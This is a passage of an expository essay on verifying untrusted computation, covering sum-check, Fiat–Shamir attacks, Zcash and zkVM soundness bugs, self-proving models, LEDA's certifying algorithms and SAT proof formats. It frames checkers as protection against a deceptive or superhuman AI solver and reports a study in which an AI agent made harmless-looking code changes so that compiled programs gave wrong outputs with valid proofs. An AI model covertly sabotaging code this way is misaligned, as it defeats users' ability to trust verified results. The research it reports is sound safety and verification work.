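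The prime must be larger than the largest possible count. For 100 variables of degree at most 3, a prime just above 2^100 brings the error below 10^-27. The checker then handles 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once, although the sum has 2^100 terms. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

That bound does not depend on the solver's memory, skill or computing power, but it assumes that the solver sends each polynomial before it learns the random number. A solver that knew the checker would pick x = 5 could have sent 58x + 24. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as the lie requires, and its value at 5 is 11, which is the true value. The solver could then have answered honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the checker would have accepted the lie.

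### What the honest solver has to do

To run sum-check on a formula with 100 variables, an honest solver may have to add up 2^100 terms, which no computer can do. A good SAT program might settle the same formula in seconds, but its reasoning doesn't produce the sums that sum-check requires. IP = PSPACE therefore covers many true claims that no solver could prove this way in practice.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol that lets a user with a weak computer delegate a well-defined computation to a stronger one, the solver. The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, with layers of additions and multiplications between the input at the bottom and the result at the top. After the solver claims a result, each run of sum-check reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below, until the remaining claim concerns only the input, which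 the checker has. The checker's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only very slowly with the size of each layer. A computation with a thousand layers of a million steps each takes a billion steps, while the checker goes through roughly 40 rounds per layer, or 40,000 in all.

The solver's extra work is modest too. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives it as a logarithmic factor for this protocol and a constant factor for a version that Justin Thaler published in 2013. The method suits computations that split into many parallel parts. One long chain of steps has as many layers as steps, so the checker saves no work. The circuit also needs a regular pattern, or the checker would have to read all of it.

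### Proofs that hold only against limited solvers

Sum-check and the delegation protocol are sound against every solver, regardless of its computing power. Cryptographers call a system an "argument" if it is sound only against solvers with limited computing power. Most deployed systems are arguments, largely because live exchanges between the checker and the solver are inconvenient. The checker has to be online, and a transcript can't prove the result to anyone else, because an outsider can't tell whether the checker's questions were really random.

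The Fiat–Shamir transform, which dates from 1986, removes the need for a live conversation. It replaces each random question with the output of a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles its input, applied to the conversation so far. The solver can then produce the whole exchange alone and publish it as one file that anyone can check. But a dishonest solver can now make many attempts, where a live checker would allow only one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the solver can alter its first message slightly and recompute the questions a trillion times, which ordinary hardware can manage. Designers therefore aim for error bounds near 2^-128.

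The transform is provably sound if the hash function behaves like a completely random function, which no real one does. Researchers had long known of protocols that are insecure for this reason, but those had been designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard one, an argument built on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's delegation protocol. For any hash function, an attacker can construct a program and an accepted proof that it returned a result it did not return. The program computes the hash function as one of its steps, which gives the attacker the same advantage as knowing in advance that x will be 5. The attacker can also rewrite someone else's program so that it behaves identically but allows false proofs of any output the attacker chooses.

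Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), finds the paper exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to break real systems, because the situation remains contrived. His assessment seems right if the user wrote the program, but it is less reassuring if the solver also writes the program whose execution it proves.

Computational soundness depends partly on how much computation an attack needs, and that protection holds even against a superhuman solver. If the best attack is to try 2^128 possibilities, no foreseeable computer can carry it out, however clever the solver. Computational soundness also depends on the assumption that no better attack exists. Human cryptographers have searched for decades without finding one, but that is weak evidence that a much better mathematician would fail too. Such assumptions can also fail all at once. Many succinct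 arguments rely on elliptic curves, for example, and a large quantum computer would break those. For checking a superhuman solver's work, a live checker with its own random numbers is therefore safer wherever a protocol like sum-check applies. Where it doesn't, arguments that rely only on a hash function assume less than those that also need elliptic curves.

### The search for Mersenne primes

Since 1996, volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) have tested numbers of the form 2^p − 1. Before 2018, GIMPS accepted a result only when two independent tests agreed, and it estimated that the first test had a 1 or 2% chance of missing a new prime. A method by Robert Gerbicz then caught almost all hardware errors, which made single tests more than 99.999% reliable. The project still repeated every test, because a program could have a bug and a volunteer could forge a result.

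In 2020 it began to replace the second test with a proof based on work by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. A test is mostly a long series of squarings. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring 3 four times gives 16, modulo 101. The volunteer also sends the halfway value, 81, which splits the claim into two smaller ones, that two squarings take 3 to 81 and that two more take 81 to 16. The checker picks a random number, say 2, and uses it to merge the two claims into one. The new start is 3² · 81 = 22 and the new end is 81² · 16 = 37. Two squarings of 22 give 80 and then 37, so the checker accepts after two squarings instead of four. With millions of squarings, the solver and checker keep halving the claim. In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers.

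GIMPS reports that checking a proof takes less than 0.5% of the work of a second test, and it expected this to nearly double its output in the long run. The project describes the proofs as impossible to fake, but that is too strong. Pietrzak's protocol is sound only if nobody knows the size of the group of numbers in which the squaring takes place. If the number under test is prime, that size is one less than the number. Cryptographers showed that for Proth numbers, a related family, a malicious volunteer can use this to make the checker accept a false proof that a prime is composite.

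This weakness matters little here, because a volunteer who finds a record prime wants the credit for it. The project also doesn't rely on the proofs to announce a prime. The current record, from October 2024, has 41,024,320 digits, and according to heise online's *M136279841* (2024), several independent systems spent about a week confirming it with other methods. The proofs have worked well against faulty hardware and lazy volunteers, but nobody has had much reason to attack them.

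### Forged proofs and stolen money

Blockchains use succinct arguments in settings where people can earn millions from a false one. The cryptocurrency Zcash hides the amounts people send, so each private transaction includes a proof that the sender hasn't created money. If the network accepts a false proof, someone has counterfeit coins that are hard to notice because the amounts are hidden.

In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash (later named Electric Coin Company), found a flaw in the 2014 paper that described Zcash's proof system. Specialists had been able to read the paper for four years. The company fixed the flaw in an upgrade that October, disclosed it in 2019, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

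Another flaw, in a part of Zcash called the Orchard pool, lasted from May 2022 until June 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby found it on 29 May with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. On a private test network, his exploit created unlimited coins that nobody could detect. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier attacks are unlikely, partly because so many experts had missed the flaw, but they say that cryptography alone cannot establish whether any took place.

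The mistake was in the specification. A succinct proof shows that the solver knows numbers that satisfy a list of equations, and if one equation is missing, false numbers can pass. To prove that an amount is at most 7, for example, a programmer can write it as a + 2b + 4c and require each letter to be 0 or 1. The equation a(a − 1) = 0 enforces this for a. Without it, a solver can set a to 1,000 and still produce a valid proof. In Orchard, a missing constraint let false inputs into a multiplication on an elliptic curve. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reports that Josh Swihart, whose company develops Zcash, told users that the fault was in "the handwritten rules" and not in the cryptography. LEDA's matching checker had the same kind of gap, because it was missing a test.

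Zcash's price fell by more than half after the disclosure. In July its developers opened a replacement pool with a formally verified design, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). They also added a "turnstile", which limits how much money can leave the old pool. The turnstile counts coins and doesn't depend on the proofs, so it limits the damage even if a proof was false.

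Many similar flaws have come to light. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities in implementations of succinct arguments. In *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) ran six automatic bug-finders on 70 known flaws. Together, the tools found 32 when the researchers isolated the faulty code, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects. None found any of the flaws in the design of a circuit. Formal verification is spreading, but Kolozyan and colleagues found it mostly covers the equations and leaves other important parts unproved.

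Newer systems called zkVMs avoid handwritten equations for each task. They encode a whole processor once, and can then prove that any ordinary program ran correctly on it. Google used one of them, SP1, to back up its claims about breaking elliptic curves with quantum computers without revealing its designs. But a zkVM is itself large and complicated:

- Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One earned a $50,000 reward, although auditors had already examined that system.
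- *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 further flaws in production zkVMs, all of which the developers confirmed and fixed.
- *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that deliberately feed false values to four toolchains for writing such proofs. They exposed 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness.
- Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw their AI auditor found in a library for the zkVM OpenVM, which let a solver forge one type of cryptographic check.

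Even a flawless zkVM proves only that the compiled program ran correctly, and the compiler may have changed what the program does. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could make a program on SP1 produce a wrong output with a valid proof. Existing programs hardly ever triggered these bugs. The researchers then had an AI agent try to trigger them on purpose by making harmless-looking changes to 20 projects. It succeeded in 11, at a median cost of about $40 each. Most of these changes only made the program fail on valid inputs, but four produced wrong outputs. In one of the four, the new code for a photo editor was correct as written, but the compiled version left the photo unchanged when a user asked for the strongest darkening. SP1 would have certified the unchanged photo as the darkened one.

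Attackers have also made money from such flaws. In June 2026 thieves took about $2 million from each of two abandoned Aztec network contracts, according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* (2026). The security firm BlockSec blamed both thefts on a failure to tie the proof to the public values the contract acted on. That September the payments network Payy lost about $1.9 million. Tan and colleagues note that Payy's own equations were correct and the bug was in the proof system it had built on.

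None of these cases contradicts the error bound for sum-check. Apart from the 2014 paper and the attack on Fiat–Shamir, the errors were in equations, libraries, compilers and contracts, all of which are part of the trusted computing base. That base is far larger here than for a short checker like LEDA's. Orchard's flaw went unnoticed for four years, so the count of known flaws is also too low by an unknown amount.

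### Models that prove their own answers

A language model's accuracy is normally reported as an average, from which a user can learn little about any single answer. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is correct. They call this a self-proving model.

The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by also supplying the equation 84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6. The checker confirms the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that answers 3 can't supply such an equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple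 of 6.

A small model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved its answer about 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded proofs the checker accepted raised this to 78%. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation gave the best result, 96%. Without any training on proofs, the same kind of model got nearly all the answers right but could prove none of them.

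*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the two halves of the guarantee differ in strength. Soundness holds for every input and against every solver, including a hostile model that someone has swapped in. When the model fails, the checker rejects its output, so the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one. The success rate is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, so a model that succeeds 96% of the time could still fail on every input a particular user cares about. The rate may also drop on unfamiliar inputs.

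All of this depends on a checker that people can specify exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) names this as a limit of self-proving models and related work, and studies systems in which the checker is a trained model. Such checkers could judge tasks that nobody can specify, but they lose the guarantee that holds against every solver. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a checker may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its ability. The paper therefore makes no formal claim of soundness for its method, and aims only to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments. A solver more capable than its checker would often work near that limit, and nobody has a bound like nd/p on how often it would get a false answer accepted.

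## How do certifying algorithms justify each answer?

A certifying algorithm sends a certificate with every output. Its checker seldom needs random numbers and doesn't query the solver, so a deceptive solver can't benefit from remembering earlier queries. In the 1990s Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made certifying algorithms standard in LEDA, their library of graph and geometry programs. They later surveyed the field with Ross McConnell and Pascal Schweitzer, and the four argued that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. They also called the idea ancient. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers along with an equation that proves the result. The self-proving models learned to supply the same equation.

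### The bug in LEDA's planarity test

A graph is planar if someone can draw it without any edges crossing. In 1991 the LEDA software library gained a program that tests for planarity, based on a method by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan. Its developers had tried it on only a few graphs. Two years later a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher needed several days to find the bug. Hopcroft and Tarjan's method was correct, but the code implemented it incorrectly.

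Users could check only one of the program's two answers. When it answered "planar", it returned a way to draw the graph, but it gave no evidence for "non-planar". Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check, and the next version of LEDA certified both answers. To find a certificate for "non-planar", the new version went through the edges one at a time and deleted each edge that the graph could lose without becoming planar. This took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the old test took time proportional to the size. A certifying test as fast as the old one came a few years later.

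In his lecture, Mehlhorn dates the library-wide rule to 1995 and claims that no large library had adopted it earlier. By then a second major LEDA program, which finds the smallest convex shape around a set of points, had also turned out to be wrong. Writing checkers also exposed gaps in the specifications. For instance, an early program for splitting a graph into well-connected parts relied on the unstated assumption that every vertex had at least one edge. According to McConnell and colleagues, the rule greatly increased LEDA's reliability, although large parts of the library, such as its number types, still had no certificates in 2010.

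### Valid and invalid inputs

McConnell and colleagues describe a task by two conditions. The precondition φ(x) states which inputs are valid, and the postcondition ψ(x, y) states when y is a correct output for x. The checker applies a test W(x, y, w), called the witness predicate, to the input, output and certificate. It must satisfy

if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y).

They also require that W be easy to test and that the implication be easy to prove, though they deliberately leave both requirements informal. Without these, a programmer could define W as "w records a run of my program on x that ended with y". That is easy to test, but proving the implication would mean proving the program correct. Defining W as ψ itself makes the implication trivial, but testing W may then be as hard as solving the original problem.

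McConnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of certifying algorithm by what they guarantee when the input may be invalid:

- A strongly certifying algorithm always halts. Its certificate proves either that the input is invalid or that the output is correct, and the user learns which.
- An ordinary certifying algorithm always halts, but its certificate proves only that at least one of these two things is true.
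- A weakly certifying algorithm gives the same proof as an ordinary one if it halts, but on an invalid input it may run forever.

One strongly certifying algorithm colours any planar graph with five colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Given a non-planar graph, it returns either a correct colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar. Binary search is an ordinary certifying algorithm, because when it doesn't find a number, the two neighbouring entries it returns prove only that the number is absent or that the list is out of order. A program that tries random assignments until one satisfies a logical formula is weakly certifying if the valid inputs are the satisfiable formulas, because it never stops on any other formula.

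If every input is valid, the three kinds coincide.

### Why no larger matching exists

Suppose six people have to form pairs, and the only pairs willing to work together are x–p, x–q, x–a, a–b, b–c and a–c. These pairs are the edges of a graph. A solver returns the matching x–p and a–b, which leaves q and c without partners. A user may wonder whether a different matching would give everyone a partner.

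The certificate is an odd-set cover, which labels each vertex with a number. Every edge must either touch a vertex labelled 1 or join two vertices that share a label of 2 or more. Here the solver labels x with 1, labels a, b and c with 2, and labels p and q with 0. The edges x–p, x–q and x–a touch x, and the other three edges join vertices labelled 2.

Any matching contains at most one edge that touches x, because two such edges would share x. It also contains at most one edge among a, b and c, because each edge uses up two of the three vertices. Every edge in the graph belongs to one of these two groups, so no matching has more than two edges. In general, if nᵢ vertices have label i, no matching can have more edges than

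n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The checker confirms that the chosen edges belong to the graph, that no two share a vertex, that the labels obey the rule, and that the number of chosen edges equals the bound. If the solver had returned only the edge x–a, it would need a cover whose bound is 1. No such cover exists, because the graph has a matching with two edges, so every cover's bound must be at least 2.

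In 1965 Jack Edmonds gave the first efficient algorithm for finding maximum matchings, and it produces these covers. Every maximum matching has a cover whose bound equals the matching's size, so a correct solver can always supply a certificate.

### Certificates for both planarity answers

An obvious certificate for "planar" is a drawing, but it is not easy to check quickly that no lines in a drawing cross. LEDA instead lists each vertex's neighbours in anticlockwise order. Take a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth vertex in the middle with edges to all three corners. The lists are:

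- 1: 2, 4, 3
- 2: 3, 4, 1
- 3: 1, 4, 2
- 4: 3, 1, 2

The checker follows the edges from vertex to vertex. At each vertex, it leaves towards the neighbour listed after the one it came from, or towards the first in the list if it came from the last. Going from 1 to 2, it continues to 3 and back to 1, which closes a loop. It starts new loops until it has used every edge once in each direction. Here it finds four loops, which are the boundaries of the drawing's four regions, including the one outside the triangle.

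By Euler's formula, a connected planar drawing with n vertices, m edges and f regions satisfies n + f = m + 2. Conversely, if the lists for a connected graph satisfy the formula, the graph can be drawn without crossings. Here 4 + 4 = 6 + 2, so the checker accepts. If the solver had listed the neighbours of vertex 4 in the opposite order, the checker would have found only two loops and rejected the certificate.

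When the answer is "non-planar", the certificate is a part of the graph that nobody can draw without crossings. This part is either five vertices all joined to one another, or two groups of three vertices with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other. In both forms, the edges may have extra vertices along them. The first form has ten edges. Each edge borders at most two regions and each region needs at least three edges, so a drawing without crossings could have at most six regions, but Euler's formula requires seven. The second form has nine edges and each region needs at least four, so a drawing could have at most four regions, but the formula requires five.

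Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of these two forms, so a certificate always exists. Only the solver's designer needs this guarantee, as with odd cycles in two-colouring. McConnell and colleagues point out that other theorems of this type can also supply certificates.

### Linear programming as a source of certificates

Linear programming is the most general source of such certificates. For example, a linear program might be to find the largest value of 5s + 3t when s and t are not negative, s + t is at most 4, and 2s + t is at most 6. A solver returns s = 2 and t = 2, which gives 16. As a certificate, it also returns one multiplier for each upper limit, here 1 and 2. Adding the first limit to twice the second gives 5s + 3t ≤ 4 + 12 = 16, so no larger value is possible.

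In matrix notation the task is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The multipliers form a vector u ≥ 0 with uᵀA ≥ cᵀ, and any such vector gives the bound

cᵀx ≤ uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb.

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is another linear program, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, if both programs have solutions, their best values are equal, so the best solution always has a certificate.

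The odd-set cover works the same way. Each edge has a variable that is 1 if the matching includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The variables of the edges at x add up to at most 1, and so do the variables of the three edges among a, b and c. Adding these two limits gives the bound of 2. Limits on single vertices would not be enough, because a linear program could then give each edge of the triangle the value ½ and reach a total of 2½. Choosing the right limits is often the hard part of designing a certificate. Duality also covers network flows, where the certificate is a set of edges that separates the source from the destination. No flow can exceed the total capacity of those edges. McConnell and colleagues report that most of LEDA's network and matching checkers come from duality.

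Solvers such as CPLEX and SoPlex round their arithmetic, so the two values rarely match exactly, and both programs have failed on some problems. However, they also report which limits determine the best solution. A checker can use this information to recompute the solution and the multipliers in exact fractions, so only the check needs slow exact arithmetic.

### Does every program have a certificate?

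McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a weakly certifying version that takes at most a constant factor longer. If all inputs are valid, this version is strongly certifying. For an input x and output y, the certificate consists of the program's text, the correctness proof, and a full record of the program's run on x. The checker runs a proof checker on the proof, then replays the record and confirms that it ends with y. Since the proof shows that the program is correct on every valid input, and the record shows that it returns y on x, y must be correct if x is valid.

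Mehlhorn had expected the opposite result and still thought in his 2014 lecture that it should be true, although he could prove the theorem for every formal version of the question he had tried.

The construction has little practical use. Programmers turn to certificates because correctness proofs are too hard to write, and this certificate contains such a proof. Replaying the run also takes about as long as the original computation, and the solver's owner has to reveal the code. McConnell and colleagues concede this but find the theorem encouraging because it guarantees that a designer who tries hard enough will find a certificate.

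That is too optimistic if the designer wants a short certificate. For a "no" to three-colouring, the record of the run may be exponentially long, and the theorem provides no shorter certificate. McConnell and colleagues chose not to require short certificates, because that would have limited certifying algorithms to problems where both "yes" and "no" have short proofs. Designers do certify answers to harder problems, with the logs of modern logic solvers as the main example, but the certificates can be enormous.

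The theorem would be false without the word "weakly". One counterexample is the task of running a given program on a given input, where the pair is valid only if the program eventually stops. A weakly certifying algorithm can run the program, but an ordinary certifying algorithm must halt even on invalid pairs, so it would in effect have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### A certificate that took decades

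In 1973 Hopcroft and Tarjan published a fast test for whether a graph is 3-connected, meaning that it stays in one piece after the removal of any two vertices. When Carsten Gutwenger and Petra Mutzel implemented the test, they found that it wrongly classified some graphs as 3-connected, and they published a correction in 2000. The error was in the published method, so even a perfect implementation would have given wrong answers.

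An algorithm can easily certify that a graph is not 3-connected by naming two vertices whose removal splits it. To certify that a graph is 3-connected, McConnell and colleagues use a series of contractions, each of which merges the two ends of an edge into one vertex that keeps the neighbours of both. If each end had at least three neighbours and the graph after the contraction is 3-connected, then the graph before it was too. The certificate lists contractions that reduce the graph to four vertices that are all joined to one another, which is a 3-connected graph. For a wheel with a hub and four rim vertices, contracting one rim edge is enough.

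In 2010, 37 years after Hopcroft and Tarjan's test, there was still no certifying test as fast. Jens Schmidt later found one. Even a slow certifying algorithm is useful, because it can handle small graphs directly and produce reliable test cases for the fast program.

### Who checks the checker?

Until 2011 Mehlhorn justified trusting checkers by saying that they are so simple that one can assume they are correct. Alkassar, Mehlhorn and colleagues then formally verified three of LEDA's checkers, for connected graphs, shortest paths and maximum matchings. They proved that each checker halts on every valid input and accepts exactly those triples of input, output and witness that satisfy the witness predicate, and that the predicate implies a correct output. They used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, for the code and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL for the mathematics. Because LEDA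 is written in C++, they verified C versions of the checkers rather than LEDA's own code. For connectedness they covered only "yes" answers.

This work uncovered the missing test in the matching checker. In the example with six people, a solver could have exploited the omission by returning x–a, b–c and p–q, even though p and q are unwilling to work together. If the solver changes the labels of p and q to 3, the labels still obey the rule and the bound rises to 3, so the checker accepts. The group's 2011 introduction to certifying algorithms describes the omission more broadly, as a failure to test whether the chosen edges form a matching.

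In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl* (2014), Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn moved the whole proof into Isabelle. They verified a checker for "non-planar" answers and repeated the work on connectedness. A parser from the seL4 project, which had verified an entire operating-system kernel, translated the C code into Isabelle, and a tool called AutoCorres simplified the result. Noschinski and colleagues acknowledge that they have to trust the parser as well as Isabelle's kernel, though the parser is much simpler than VCC. They also have to trust the compiler and hardware, although Mehlhorn has claimed that users now need to trust only Isabelle's kernel.

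The second proof exposed a weakness in the team's already verified connectedness checker. To certify that a graph is connected, the solver sends a tree that reaches every vertex, along with each vertex's distance from the root. The checker stored these distances in a number type whose maximum is usually 65,535. A chain of 200,000 vertices is connected, but its only such tree is the chain itself, and whichever vertex is the root, some other vertex is at least 100,000 steps away. No solver could therefore produce a valid certificate for it. The first proof was still correct, because the checker accepted exactly the right certificates, but the team had not proved that every connected graph has a certificate whose distances fit in that number type. Users could have lost correct answers, but the checker would never have accepted a wrong one.

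Verifying the checkers took moderate effort. Noschinski and colleagues found that verifying the connectedness checker took about as much work in Isabelle alone as it had with VCC. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah needed about 450 lines for the shortest-path checker and its verification, not counting the existing libraries she used. She wrote the checker in Simpl, a language for describing programs inside Isabelle, and left the C version for later.

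### Cost and spread

How much certification slows an algorithm depends on the problem. For two-colouring, flows and matchings, the best known algorithms already produce certificates, and McConnell and colleagues call the overhead of checking them negligible. For planarity, certification multiplies the running time by 2 to 10. Users can turn off LEDA's checkers when speed matters more.

By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. Mehlhorn's later examples from outside LEDA include the travelling salesman problem and systems of polynomial equations. Others have combined certificates with verified checkers for new tasks. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2018), for example, describes a tool that checks claims about how much rounding can change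 a program's results.

More recently, researchers have applied the approach to tools that analyse other programs. Beyer (2025) presented this work in *Certifying Software Verification* at a Dagstuhl meeting on certifying algorithms, and pointed to a 2024 paper on version 2.0 of "software verification witnesses". In a witness, an analysis tool records why it judged a program correct or faulty. For a faulty program, the witness can describe a run that leads to the error, which a checker can confirm fairly easily. For a correct program, it can state facts that hold every time the program goes round a loop. The checker then has to prove that these facts hold on every possible run, so it has to be far more complicated than LEDA's checkers.

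## How did logic solvers come to supply a proof with every negative answer?

Engineers use SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, to find errors in chips and software. They write a formula that is true exactly when the design has a certain kind of error, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the design has no such error. Engineers hope for this answer, but it is the one they can't easily check. For decades most solvers gave it without any evidence. The leading solvers can now write a proof each time they give it, which makes them certifying algorithms, although the proofs can be large enough to fill a disk.

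### Why a "no" is hard to certify

A solver's input is a list of clauses, each made of variables or negated variables joined by "or", such as "a or not b". The solver answers "yes" if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once, and "no" otherwise. As with three-colouring, a "yes" is easy to check, by testing the solver's assignment on every clause, but no known kind of certificate is short for every "no".

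Route planning has the same asymmetry. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could add up its length. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that no trip was shorter, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

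How hard SAT is in the worst case has recently become an open question again. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three parts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on some formulas with n variables. On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, and Anthropic then released its own disproof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as O(n log log n/√(log n)) and notes that a proof in Lean, a proof assistant, covers a slightly weaker bound. He had not verified the result but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false.

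Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who introduced ETH, are reviewing the work with Ryan Williams, but they asked that nobody take their involvement as a certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Specialists' papers from November differ in tone. One is titled *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously says that the preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Eurasia Review still called the results claims on 3 December.

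Even if the disproof stands, it won't help anyone solve or certify large formulas. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1 in the O, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, hardly better than trying every assignment. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) adds that the reported algorithms don't refute a weaker hypothesis, under which the exponent can't shrink to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

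### Wrong answers from good solvers

Practical solvers run much faster on real formulas than in the worst case because they exploit the formulas' structure. They do this with heavily optimised code that keeps simplifying the formula during the search. Two simplifications that are each correct can be wrong in combination, and a programmer may not notice.

Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010), in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, tested solvers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs. Some solvers crashed, some returned assignments that didn't satisfy the formula, and some gave the wrong verdict. Testing the assignment exposes a wrong "satisfiable", but a wrong "unsatisfiable" is discovered only if someone finds a solution. Fuzzers can make this possible by using small formulas that other solvers can handle. If only one solver could finish a hard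 industrial formula, there would be nothing to compare its answer with.

### A proof in two lines

These four clauses cannot all be true:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A solver can prove it in two steps, by adding the clause "a" and then the empty clause, which has no parts and so can never be true.

To check the first step, the checker assumes the opposite, that a is false. Then b is the only part of clause 1 that can be true, so b must be true. But that makes both parts of clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so a is true in every solution, and the checker adds "a" to the list as clause 5.

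The checker has nothing to assume for the empty clause. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and both parts of clause 4 are then false. Because the checker reaches this contradiction without assuming anything, the formula has no solution.

Filling in the values that clauses force is called unit propagation. The checker never tries values that aren't forced, so if propagation stops without a contradiction, it rejects the step, even if the new clause does follow from the others. The solver must then supply smaller steps.

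Evgueni Goldberg and Yakov Novikov proposed proofs of this kind in 2003. These proofs suit modern solvers, which already work by adding clauses. Such a solver guesses a value and propagates it. If it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. In the example, it might guess that a is false, reach a contradiction from clauses 1 and 2, and learn the clause "a". Every clause learned this way passes the propagation test, called reverse unit propagation (RUP), so the solver can log its proof just by printing each clause as it learns it.

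### What DRAT adds

DRAT, the format that became standard, extends these proofs in two ways. One is deletion, which the D stands for. Solvers regularly discard clauses that no longer seem useful, and a checker that kept them all would get steadily slower. The solver therefore logs its deletions too, so the checker can discard the same clauses. This is safe because removing a clause can never make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

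RAT ("resolution asymmetric tautology") lets a solver add clauses that don't follow from the formula. Suppose the only clause is "a or b". The clause "a" doesn't follow from it, because a could be false and b true. But no clause contains "not a", so making a true can't make any clause false. If the formula has a solution, it therefore has one in which a is true, so the solver may add "a".

A solver can add a clause C that contains a, even if other clauses contain "not a", provided C passes a check. For each such clause D, the checker removes "not a" from D, joins the rest to C, and applies the propagation test to the result. If every joined clause passes, C is safe to add, because any solution of the formula that makes C false can be repaired by changing a from false to true. This change makes C true and could only make a clause D false if D relied on "not a". But the joined clause was true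 before the change and C was false, so some other part of D was already true, and it remains true.

Solvers need this rule because many of their simplifications remove some solutions while keeping at least one. The rule also lets them introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable x that stands for "a and b", which can make a proof exponentially shorter. The clauses in a DRAT proof therefore do not all follow from the original formula. The proof establishes only that the formula has no solution, which is all that a negative answer requires.

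### Hints for a simpler checker

A DRAT checker has to work out for itself which clauses force a value, and there may be millions to look through. It needs the same fast data structures as a solver, so its code is fairly complicated. LRAT, a format that Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2017), removes the search. Each clause has a number, and each step lists the clauses that the checker should use, in order. The example becomes:

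- clause 5: a, using 1 and 2;
- clause 6: empty, using 5, 3 and 4.

The checker looks up clause 1, finds that it forces b, then looks up clause 2 and finds that every literal in it is false. If a listed clause neither forces a value nor produces a contradiction, the checker rejects the proof.

A program this simple can realistically be formally verified. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen wrote cake_lpr, which checks LRAT proofs and an extension called LPR. They used the verified compiler CakeML to prove it correct down to the machine code, so the user doesn't have to trust an ordinary compiler. A separate program can write the hints for the solver. SAT Competition's *Output Format* describes an arrangement in which an unverified program, dpr-trim, reads the solver's proof before a verified checker makes the final decision. If a bug in dpr-trim produces a wrong hint, cake_lpr rejects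 the proof, so dpr-trim is outside the trusted computing base. Peter Lammich's GRAT divides the work in the same way.

### A condition of entry

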